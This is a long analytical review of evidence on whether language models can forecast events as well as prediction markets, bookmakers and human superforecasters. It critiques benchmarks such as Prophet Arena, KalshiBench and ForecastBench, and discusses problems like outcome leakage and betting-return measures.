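The return on cheap contracts depended on the weighting. The loss shrank to 6.3% when every contract had equal weight, and became a gain of 4.1% when every event had equal weight, so that all the contracts on one presidential race counted as one. Cheap contracts did worst in events with many candidates or outcomes, and in the events where people spent most on them. A study that samples contracts at random will therefore find a larger bias than one that samples events.

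The bias was strong in politics, where buyers of cheap contracts lost 46% of the money they spent on them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no sign of it in sport, where cheap contracts made a small average profit that could be due to chance.

### Closing odds in sport

Bookmakers' closing odds have a longer record. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, collected them for 479,440 football matches in 818 leagues between 2005 and 2015. They averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers for each result, converted the average into an implied probability, and grouped results with similar probabilities. The share of home wins in each group rose almost exactly in line with the implied probability. A straight line with a slope of 1.003 explained 99.9% of the variation between groups, and the results for away wins and draws were similar.

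The 99.9% describes averages over large groups of matches. It shows that the odds were well calibrated, but individual matches remained hard to predict.

The fitted line for home wins was also 3.4 percentage points too low, because the implied probabilities still included the bookmakers' margin. The same shortfall reduces returns more on outsiders than on favourites, which is again the favourite-longshot bias. According to the line, home sides with an implied probability of 70% won about 67% of the time, so backing them at average odds lost about 5% of the stake. Home sides at 10% won less than 7% of the time, and backing them lost about a third of the stake.

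A smaller study also supports the accuracy of football odds. According to the University of Reading, James Reade and Carl Singleton tested the odds of 51 online bookmakers on more than 16,000 English matches and found that the odds were generally unbiased and the market was efficient. They also found that bookmakers did not fully use the information in their competitors' odds.

Kaunitz and colleagues had built a betting strategy on that weakness. They treated the average odds as the best available estimate, rather than making their own forecasts, and looked for a single bookmaker whose odds were unusually high. If the average odds on a home win were 2.00, for instance, they would bet if a bookmaker offered more than 2.22. The fitted line puts the true chance at about 47%, so a bet at 2.22 has an expected profit of about 4%.

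The rule selected 56,435 bets from ten years of closing odds and returned 3.5%, while random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. The 3.5% figure somewhat overstates what a bettor could have earned, because the researchers chose the threshold by trying several values on simulated bets, and nobody can reliably bet at the closing moment. They then simulated bets placed one to five hours before kick-off over a new six-month period, and these returned 9.9%. Cosmos' *How to break the bookmakers* reports that they finally bet their own money for five months and made 8.5%.

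Within weeks of the first real bets, some bookmakers severely limited the researchers' accounts, and the limits eventually forced the researchers to stop betting. Even losing customers can be limited. According to InGame, an executive of the US betting company Fanatics told a regulator that nearly half of the customers it had limited were losing money at the time. The company looks at how people bet rather than at their results. Bookmakers could also limit a customer who uses a language model to find generous odds, so the customer may not be able to make the profit shown in a simulation at those odds.

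### Election models against Kalshi

Statistical election forecasts are closely comparable to language models because both give probabilities that a trader can compare with a price. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested three well-known poll-based models against Kalshi in the month before the 2024 US election. For each model, a hypothetical trader bought one contract per contest every day, on the side to which the model gave a higher probability than the market did. The table shows the return before fees for the two models that covered more than the national race.

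| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | −92% | −100% |
| Presidential race by state | $48 million | −8% | −1% |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | +5% | −7% |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | +58% | no forecast |

The third model, Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, lost 92% on the national race. No model made money in any group of presidential contests, but FiveThirtyEight's earned 58 cents per dollar in the House districts, where its Brier score was also better than Kalshi's (0.192 against 0.241).

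Crane and Strumpf read this as evidence that money makes prices accurate, but a single election is a weak test. Kalshi put Donald Trump's chances at about 57% on average, and the models put them at about 50%, so the imaginary trader bought Kamala Harris contracts on most days and lost nearly everything when she lost. At 43 cents, the same purchases would have more than doubled the trader's money if she had won. Bets repeated over 30 days are not 30 independent tests, and state results tend to move together.

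The profit in the House districts has a different weakness, which is its small sample. Kalshi opened these contracts only six days before the election, and the trader bought at most 139 of them, for less than $139 in total. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that this is too little data to tell whether prices were off because few people traded these contracts or because the market happened to do badly that week.

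They also found that prices differed between markets. Polymarket's prices gave Trump a slightly higher chance of winning than Kalshi's did, and a trader who used them as forecasts would have earned 73 cents per dollar betting on the national race on Kalshi. A forecaster could therefore have beaten one heavily traded market by copying another's prices.

### Beating a liquid price and a thin one

Sport accounts for roughly 90% of trading volume on Kalshi, according to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), and for 37% of the money spent on Polymarket in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data. An exchange with a large total volume may therefore have little money in its contract on a vaccine or a new law.

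Closing odds on a football match are about the hardest price to beat, because by kick-off team news is public and bettors have had time to act on it. A model that forecast results more accurately than these odds over thousands of matches would have to account for something that bookmakers and bettors had missed.

In a thin market, the market's forecast may be unclear. Bürgi and colleagues describe Kalshi's contract on whether US inflation for April 2025 would exceed 0.3%. Six days before the figure came out, the site showed a chance of 28%, the price of the last trade, but the cheapest "Yes" contract on offer cost 32 cents, and only $33.60 worth was available at that price. A model's forecast of 31% would seem to offer an edge of three points, but even if it was exactly right, anyone who bought at 32 cents would lose about 3% on average before fees.

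Thin markets can also miss important news. Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 averaged only $8,000 in trading. According to Asterisk, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a threshold, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and they did. More money does not reliably fix this, however. Asterisk's analysis found that markets with more trading were more accurate only among those lasting at least 90 days. (Its author runs a company that provides AI forecasts, which compete with prediction markets.)

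A model can beat a heavily traded price without knowing anything new about the event. Calibration error accounts for 0.024 of the 0.119 Brier score that Le reports for Kalshi's political prices. A formula that moved each price away from 50% by the right amount could have removed most of that error and improved the score by up to a fifth. Researchers who test language models on political questions should therefore compare them with both the raw price and a corrected one, using earlier contracts to estimate the correction. They should do the same for sports contracts more than a month from resolution, where Le's slope is 1.74, about as steep as in politics.

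## Tests on resolved questions without the market price

A quick way to test a model's forecasts is to ask it about markets that have already settled. Researchers collect questions from an exchange or forecasting site, hide the price and the outcome, ask the model for the probability of "Yes", and score its answers. They can grade thousands of forecasts immediately, whereas a forecast of next year's election can't be graded until the result is known.

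*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported Brier scores on 914 questions of 0.208 for the best unassisted model, 0.179 for the paper's own system with news search, and 0.149 for the human crowd. The system beat the crowd only on questions where the crowd was unsure. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) pooled the forecasts of twelve models without search. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the pooled forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people, but the comparison covered only 31 questions, too few to detect a modest difference.

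### How the answer leaks

The main danger is leakage, in which a model receives information about the outcome it is supposed to forecast. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is nearly certain Argentina will win the 2022 World Cup because its training data include reports of the tournament.

Researchers therefore prefer questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. These dates are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It did not report a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press was already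 discussing a visit in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only questions that resolved after the model's release.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leakage moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times the original, so the Brier score falls by a share of

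$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w).$$

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If partial memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that full memory would bring.

Zhang and Stadie also planted leaks. They trained two copies of an open-weight model on the same extra text, except that one copy's news-style documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's omitted them. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04. Many of the gaps between competing models are no larger than 0.01.

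The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

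Web search is another source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages about 393 resolved questions, using Google's date filter to exclude anything published after each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong hint from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

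Some of these pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by what it omits. For example, a timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war shows that there was none by 2024.

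El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages on 93 questions. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer. The researchers had chosen questions for which Google returned the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

### Checks that work and checks that don't

Some researchers tell the model to ignore information from after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models and 477 questions, telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on questions that resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones. On average, the instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

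Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The study's reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, avoided mentioning later events in 98.8% of their explanations, yet their forecasts showed larger gaps than those of other models.

Later questions might be harder, so the study also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data cover those months, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data stop earlier, scored 0.204. Their scores were similar on questions from after both models' training data end. This is good evidence that later training data gave DeepSeek an advantage, but some of that advantage may be legitimate, since DeepSeek also had more recent background knowledge.

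The same difficulty undermines the most common check, which compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any of the outcomes. Relative to the human crowd, four of them still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by as much as 0.061. An auditor would normally treat this pattern as leakage, but it arose because the models' training data was more informative about the months just after the cutoff than about later ones.

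The reverse mistake is also possible, because a model that scores similarly before and after its cutoff may still have memorised answers to the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff, since background knowledge goes out of date gradually while memory of outcomes stops abruptly. Another option is to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 when they compared it with related models' real-time forecasts. A separate comparison of four leading models, including GPT-5.5, found no significant jump, but it could only have detected leaks of at least about 0.05 to 0.11.

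### Resolved Market Forecasting

Resolved Market Forecasting, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, is the largest test described here that withheld the market price. They drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 settled Polymarket markets and gave them to four Claude and two Qwen models. Each model received only the question and could not search. About half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest after June 2025.

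| Model | Brier score, earlier questions | Brier score, later questions | Improvement on base rate, later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 | −0.018 |

On the later questions, the base rate scored 0.216, so the Claude models' error was 11% to 15% lower. The larger Qwen model's improvement over the base rate could be due to chance, and the smaller one would have done better by giving every question the same forecast.

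Newer Claude models did not forecast better than older ones. Sonnet 4.6 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1. The four models came out within about half a year of each other, so this result may not hold for upgrades in general. Qwen's larger model, with 32 billion parameters, beat its 7-billion-parameter model by 0.024.

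Three of the four Claude models did worst on sport, with scores from 0.195 to 0.205, although Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse on a leftover category called "other". Opus 4.6 did worst on geopolitics, but on only 34 questions. Kalshi's own prices also scored worse on sport than on politics in Le's data, so sports results seem to be hard to predict for everyone, and the models' poor scores don't necessarily mean that they know little about sport.

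Li and colleagues see no sharp change in scores around the cutoff, and conclude that the cutoff matters little overall. This can't rule out leakage, for the reason Zhang and Stadie give. On the earlier questions, the Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on obscure ones, but on the later questions they did worse on the heavily traded ones. This is some evidence that the models remembered famous outcomes, although the later famous events may just have been less predictable.

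The dividing date is also too early for Sonnet 4.6, which has a training cutoff of January 2026. About 480 of its 1,152 "later" questions resolved before then. Any leakage from those questions would have made its results look better, but it still failed to beat its predecessor.

The study has no market baseline, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is its biggest limitation, so it can't show whether the models' forecasts reflected anything that traders had missed. Adding a fair baseline afterwards would be difficult because each model's information ends at its training cutoff. Many of these markets may not have opened by then, so there may be no price from that date for comparison.

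### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, and tested five models on 300 of them that resolved in October and November 2025. Two of the models had cutoffs in October 2025, which left no gap between their cutoffs and the period when the questions resolved. Since 40% of the questions resolved Yes, always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time, and forecasting 40% on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.240. The models were right 64% to 69% of the time, but only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than that constant forecast.

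Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident. When they stated more than 90% confidence, between 15% and 32% of their answers were wrong. GPT-5.2, which used extended reasoning, had the highest calibration error at 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude. Nel suggests that longer reasoning makes models more confident without making them more accurate.

However, the scores may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the prompt, which asked for a "yes" or "no" answer and then for a number from 0 to 100 giving the chance of "yes". A model that answers "no" should usually give a number below 50. The counts in Nel's results suggest that most of the models often gave their confidence in their own answer instead of the chance of "yes".

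| Model | Brier score | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.433 | 231 | 1 |

If GPT-5.2 correctly answers "no" and gives 95 as its confidence in that answer, the scoring treats this as a 95% forecast of "yes". The Brier score for that question is then 0.90 instead of 0.0025. Claude's lead in calibration and the apparent harm from extended reasoning could therefore be largely due to differences in how the models interpreted the instruction. The error rates above 90% confidence are better evidence because they depend on whether the answer was right, and they still show overconfidence.

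### When news helps and when it hurts

Question-only tests leave out the news that a human forecaster would read. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, posed 150 questions to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without up to ten news extracts from before each question opened. The table averages the four models' accuracy. (Their Brier scores may suffer from the same ambiguity as KalshiBench's, since GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions but scored a dismal 0.40.)

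| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sport | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the gains in finance and sport cancelled the losses elsewhere. Each category has only 25 questions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of any difference.

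Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news misled the models. The first is recency bias. A model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 would not close above 6,050 on a given day, but reversed its forecast when given headlines about record highs. The second is giving too much weight to rumours. Given reports that US tariffs on China were "likely" to reach 150%, a model predicted that they would pass that level by the end of June. The third is a shift in definitions. A model answered a question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, incorrectly after the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

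Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with stronger protection against leakage. They let nine small open-weight models search a frozen Reddit archive, limited to posts from before the forecast date, on 216 Polymarket questions. Searching improved the Brier score of eight models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching again helped on sport and hurt on entertainment, where most questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and models without search usually forecast that correctly, but fans' excitement in the posts pushed the forecasts of models with search too high. The overall benefit may be exaggerated, because the selection favoured markets where the archive strongly supported the side that won.

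### What the missing search and prices leave unknown

These tests, run without search, are useful for comparing what models learned in training, but a person asking about Saturday's match will often use a chatbot that can look up injuries and team news. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gave twelve models news summaries on 464 questions from Metaculus. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135, well ahead of the older GPT-4o at 0.188, so newer models can forecast much better than older ones when both have current information. Expert forecasters still did significantly better than the models.

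Lu collected the news for 130 of these questions on the day they opened, so the news could not contain the outcome. The models did about as well on these questions as on the rest. This is some evidence that leaked outcomes did not inflate the models' scores, but it is not conclusive because the two groups contained different questions.

Comparisons between a model and people or markets have the same weakness when they were tested on different questions. Lu notes that o3's Brier score of 0.135 is better than the 0.149 of Halawi and colleagues' human crowd, but worse than the 0.121 of a crowd in another study. Neither comparison shows whether o3 would have beaten a crowd answering the same questions. Similarly, a bettor can't infer from a Brier score of 0.183 on Polymarket questions that the model would have found any contract worth buying.

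A model may still see the market price when the prompt leaves it out because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, training data and search results can include forecasts from prediction markets. For instance, traders on the forecasting site Manifold had been estimating since May 2023 the chance that AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds and repeats their estimate would look like a good forecaster even if it had added nothing. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving models past market prices openly and measuring whether they can improve on them.

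## Live benchmarks and tournaments that score models beside the market

When researchers collect forecasts before the outcome, no training document or edited web page can contain the answer, so they don't have to work out when a model's training data really ended. They can also record the market price at the moment of each forecast, which gives them the fair baseline that Resolved Market Forecasting lacked.

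Live tests have their own drawbacks. Researchers must wait for results, so they favour questions that resolve within days or weeks, and developers have often released newer models by the time the results appear. A little leakage is still possible, because a result may become public before the exchange settles the contract. A live test also does not stop a model from repeating a market price that it finds in its prompt or on the web.

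### How Prophet Arena works

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built on Kalshi contracts, scores models alongside market prices. Every day it adds 20 unresolved events, chosen for popularity, variety and recurrence. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" contains a separate yes-or-no contract for each team. The published results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, with 72,136 contracts in total. Sport supplied 76% of the events, entertainment 8% and politics 7%. The headline scores therefore mostly reflect sports forecasting, although the researchers found similar patterns when they gave the other subjects more weight.

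For each event, a search agent based on GPT-4o collects recent news. Every model then receives the same news extracts, the latest prices and the trading volumes, and returns a probability for each contract with a short explanation. Each later forecast is made halfway between the previous one and the closing time, so an event 16 days away gets forecasts at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before closing, then at 12 and 6 hours.

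Because every model receives the same material, differences between their forecasts come from how they use it, and these differences can be large. In an example from the University of Chicago, models that had read about the same legislative developments gave probabilities from 35% to 75% that AI regulation would become US federal law before 2026. The drawback is that GPT-4o chose the news for every model, and a stronger model might have found better material by doing its own search.

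### Accuracy and calibration against the price

The table shows the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight out of the 23 they tested. The last column is the average amount returned per dollar bet.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Money back per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
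| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |

GPT-5's Brier score was 0.003 better than the market's, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (0.178 to 0.190 for GPT-5 and 0.181 to 0.193 for the market), so the lead could easily be luck. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, though. Both forecast the same events, so a surprising result worsens both scores. Comparing them event by event would cancel much of this shared luck and could detect a smaller difference. GPT-5 was also given the market price, and a model that copied it would have scored 0.187.

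All five models had a lower calibration error than the market. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because one of them, Llama 4 Scout, had a far worse Brier score.

The calibration formula also counts every contract equally, whereas the Brier score first averages the contracts within each event. An event with 50 contracts therefore has 50 times the influence of a single-contract event on calibration, but the same influence on the Brier score. Events with that many contracts usually include some that hardly anyone trades, so part of the market's calibration error may come from out-of-date prices rather than from what traders believed.

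### One dollar on every contract

To measure whether the forecasts were worth money, Yang and colleagues simulated a bet of $1 on every contract. With a forecast of *p* and prices of *c* for "Yes" and *d* for "No", the rule is to buy "Yes" if

$$\frac{p}{c}\ \ge\ \frac{1-p}{d}$$

and "No" otherwise. This picks the side with the higher expected value according to the model. In one case described by the University of Chicago, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market price was 11 cents. A dollar bought about nine "Yes" contracts, Toronto won, and the bet paid about $9. A single win at long odds is weak evidence of skill, since a team with an 11% chance wins one match in nine.

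Across all contracts, all five models lost money. GPT-5 got back 94.3 cents per dollar, with a confidence interval of 90.1 to 98.5 cents, entirely below break-even. Claude Sonnet 4's interval was much wider and just reached break-even. Yang and colleagues write that the leading commercial models consistently outperformed the market on returns, but in their own figures, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the market baseline.

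The baseline's return of 89.9 cents is an odd standard. Its forecast always equals the price, so the two sides of the inequality always tie, and under the rule as written, a tie means buying "Yes". Taken literally, the baseline buys "Yes" on everything, including overpriced longshots. Beating it shows only that a model chose better than someone who bought "Yes" every time.

The rule also puts the models at a disadvantage because they can never decline a bet. In the earlier example, with "Yes" at 52 cents, "No" at 51 and a forecast of 50%, the model has to buy "No" even though its own forecast implies an expected loss of 2%. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do if it bet only when its forecast implied a large edge.

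A fixed one-dollar stake also magnifies errors near 0% and 100%. In a subset of 100 events, Yang and colleagues found that models usually gave lower probabilities than the market to the outcomes that later happened, and Llama 4 Scout rarely gave extreme probabilities even when the market did. If an event has a true chance of 98% and a "Yes" contract costs 97 cents, a model that forecasts 90% adds only 0.0064 to its expected Brier score through its caution. But because the model gives "No" a 10% chance and "No" contracts cost 3 cents, the betting rule would spend the dollar on 33 of them and lose a third of it on average.

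### Early forecasts and late ones

Several leading models were more accurate than the market when the event was far off, but the market overtook them as the event approached. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at combining broad background knowledge under uncertainty, while traders react faster to breaking news. Early prices may also be easier to beat because a new contract has often attracted little money. The displayed price may then differ by several cents from what a buyer would have to pay, as happened with the Kalshi inflation contract.

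The researchers excluded forecasts made within three hours of resolution. They argue that comparisons this late measure access to live information, because sports markets can stay open during play. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but it leaves out the period in which the market did best. It also means the results don't cover people who ask a chatbot for betting advice during a match.

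To see what separated the models, Yang and colleagues had another language model grade their explanations from 1 to 5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 3.66 for extracting evidence from the news. They differed far more in combining that evidence into a conclusion, where GPT-5 scored 4.14, Gemini 3.19 and Llama 4 Scout 2.29. Human graders marked 170 forecasts without seeing the AI grader's scores, and their marks differed from those scores by less than half a point on average.

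Newer models have since joined the rankings. Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting*, an undated page from a company that trains forecasting models, lists the company's own Foresight V3 first on Prophet Arena, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The company also reports that another of its models, Foresight-32B, had a Brier score of 0.199 on 251 live Polymarket questions, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. A model can outperform other models without outperforming the market price, as GPT-5's losses illustrate.

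### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead in an earlier round, in which the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. It also mentioned that the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two.

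Cowen's estimate looks much better than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards what is old or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. This process is much more complex than asking an ordinary chatbot a question.

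The evidence for parity is a set of one-sided p-values: 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it. With very few questions, almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable. The Google DeepMind result in particular could also occur if the system were slightly worse than the superforecasters.

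The systems did better on one of ForecastBench's two question types, the "dataset questions" that software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The institute says AI had caught up with superforecasters on these questions by May 2026, and by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. An entry can appear there after about ten days, once 225 of its questions have resolved. The institute thinks dataset questions may suit language models because answering them well involves looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar changes have happened before.

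"Market questions" come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and often concern one-off events that call for more judgement. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions; one anonymous entry also did. The name is a little misleading for bettors, because only Polymarket, of the four, is an exchange where people trade for real money. A good score on market questions therefore need not mean that a system beat a price at which anyone could have bought.

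The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and compares them with current systems through a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It adds that rankings may shift as more questions resolve and that the confidence intervals of many entries overlap, so the evidence points to parity rather than an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

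### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in how they compare with AI. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with a human baseline frozen in July 2024. The superforecasters in that baseline worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives.

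The objection about dates is sound, and the institute concedes it. The objection about teamwork is only partly convincing, because the benchmark uses the median of many superforecasters' answers. The median cancels some individual errors, although it can't reproduce what people learn by arguing with each other. The human score might also rise in a new round because top forecasters now use AI to find information, which has little to do with human judgement.

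Good Judgment also criticises the questions. Two of the "market questions" were whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer these using a sports database or climate record, so Good Judgment considers them effectively dataset questions, unlike the unfamiliar geopolitical problems its clients bring. It adds that the leading systems may be repackaging market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

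Good Judgment has not found language models as good as superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus for the claim that professionals have beaten AI by a large margin in every quarterly contest, which was fair for 2025 but no longer holds.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a contest series, now called FutureEval, in which a team of its best human forecasters and a team of AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score per question relative to the human team, where zero means equal accuracy.

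The scores are based on log loss, multiplied by 100. The last column converts them into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 50%.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Significant lead for professionals? | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 40.9% |
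| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 49.9% |

Metaculus gave a confidence interval of −28.6 to −11.4 for the second quarter of 2025, when the professionals were clearly ahead. A year later, in summer 2026, they led by a quarter of a point, with a p-value of 0.935. Those two numbers imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could have been modestly better, but a gap as large as the previous year's is very unlikely.

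The tie holds only for the ten best bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, about as badly as the bot team of 2024. Four individual professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places on a combined ranking, down from nine the season before.

The choice of search tool seems to matter less than the choice of bot. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used the model DeepSeek-R1 but searched for news in different ways. Their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences.

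### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to humans and bots, with about fifty questions on subjects like elections in Nepal or a US attack on Iran. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. As of 20 August, a bot called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points. Two humans followed with 621 and 588, and two more bots came next.

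Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. Winning an open contest is weaker evidence than the team comparison because, with so many entrants and so few questions, the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. In August, laertes led the best human by 40 points, or less than one point per question in a fifty-question contest. A contest that rewards only the top places also gives entrants who are behind a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts.

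de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, and cautions against concluding from them that AI forecasters are the equals of people. Still, de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans and now thinks they are close. The reason is largely the amount of work they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. In half an hour it can do research that would take de Neufville a week. It also sometimes fails to read ordinary web pages, misapplies probability or is too sure of its reasoning.

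Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these specialised systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. The estimate covers traditional questions about whether something will happen. It is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

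### Matching experts and beating a price

A bot that matches the best human forecasters may still have no profitable bets to recommend. If the bot and the professionals both give an event a 60% chance and the market price is 60 cents, the bot has matched the experts, but a buyer should expect to lose the fees. FutureEval's head-to-head score doesn't include market prices, so the summer tie doesn't show whether either team would have made money.

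Good Judgment describes a test that compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters. The Financial Times had the system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. These decisions had already been made, so the test included controls to stop the system from using later information. By Good Judgment's account, the AI only matched the market, and according to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on trackers based on market prices. The sample is small because the Federal Reserve schedules only eight such meetings a year.

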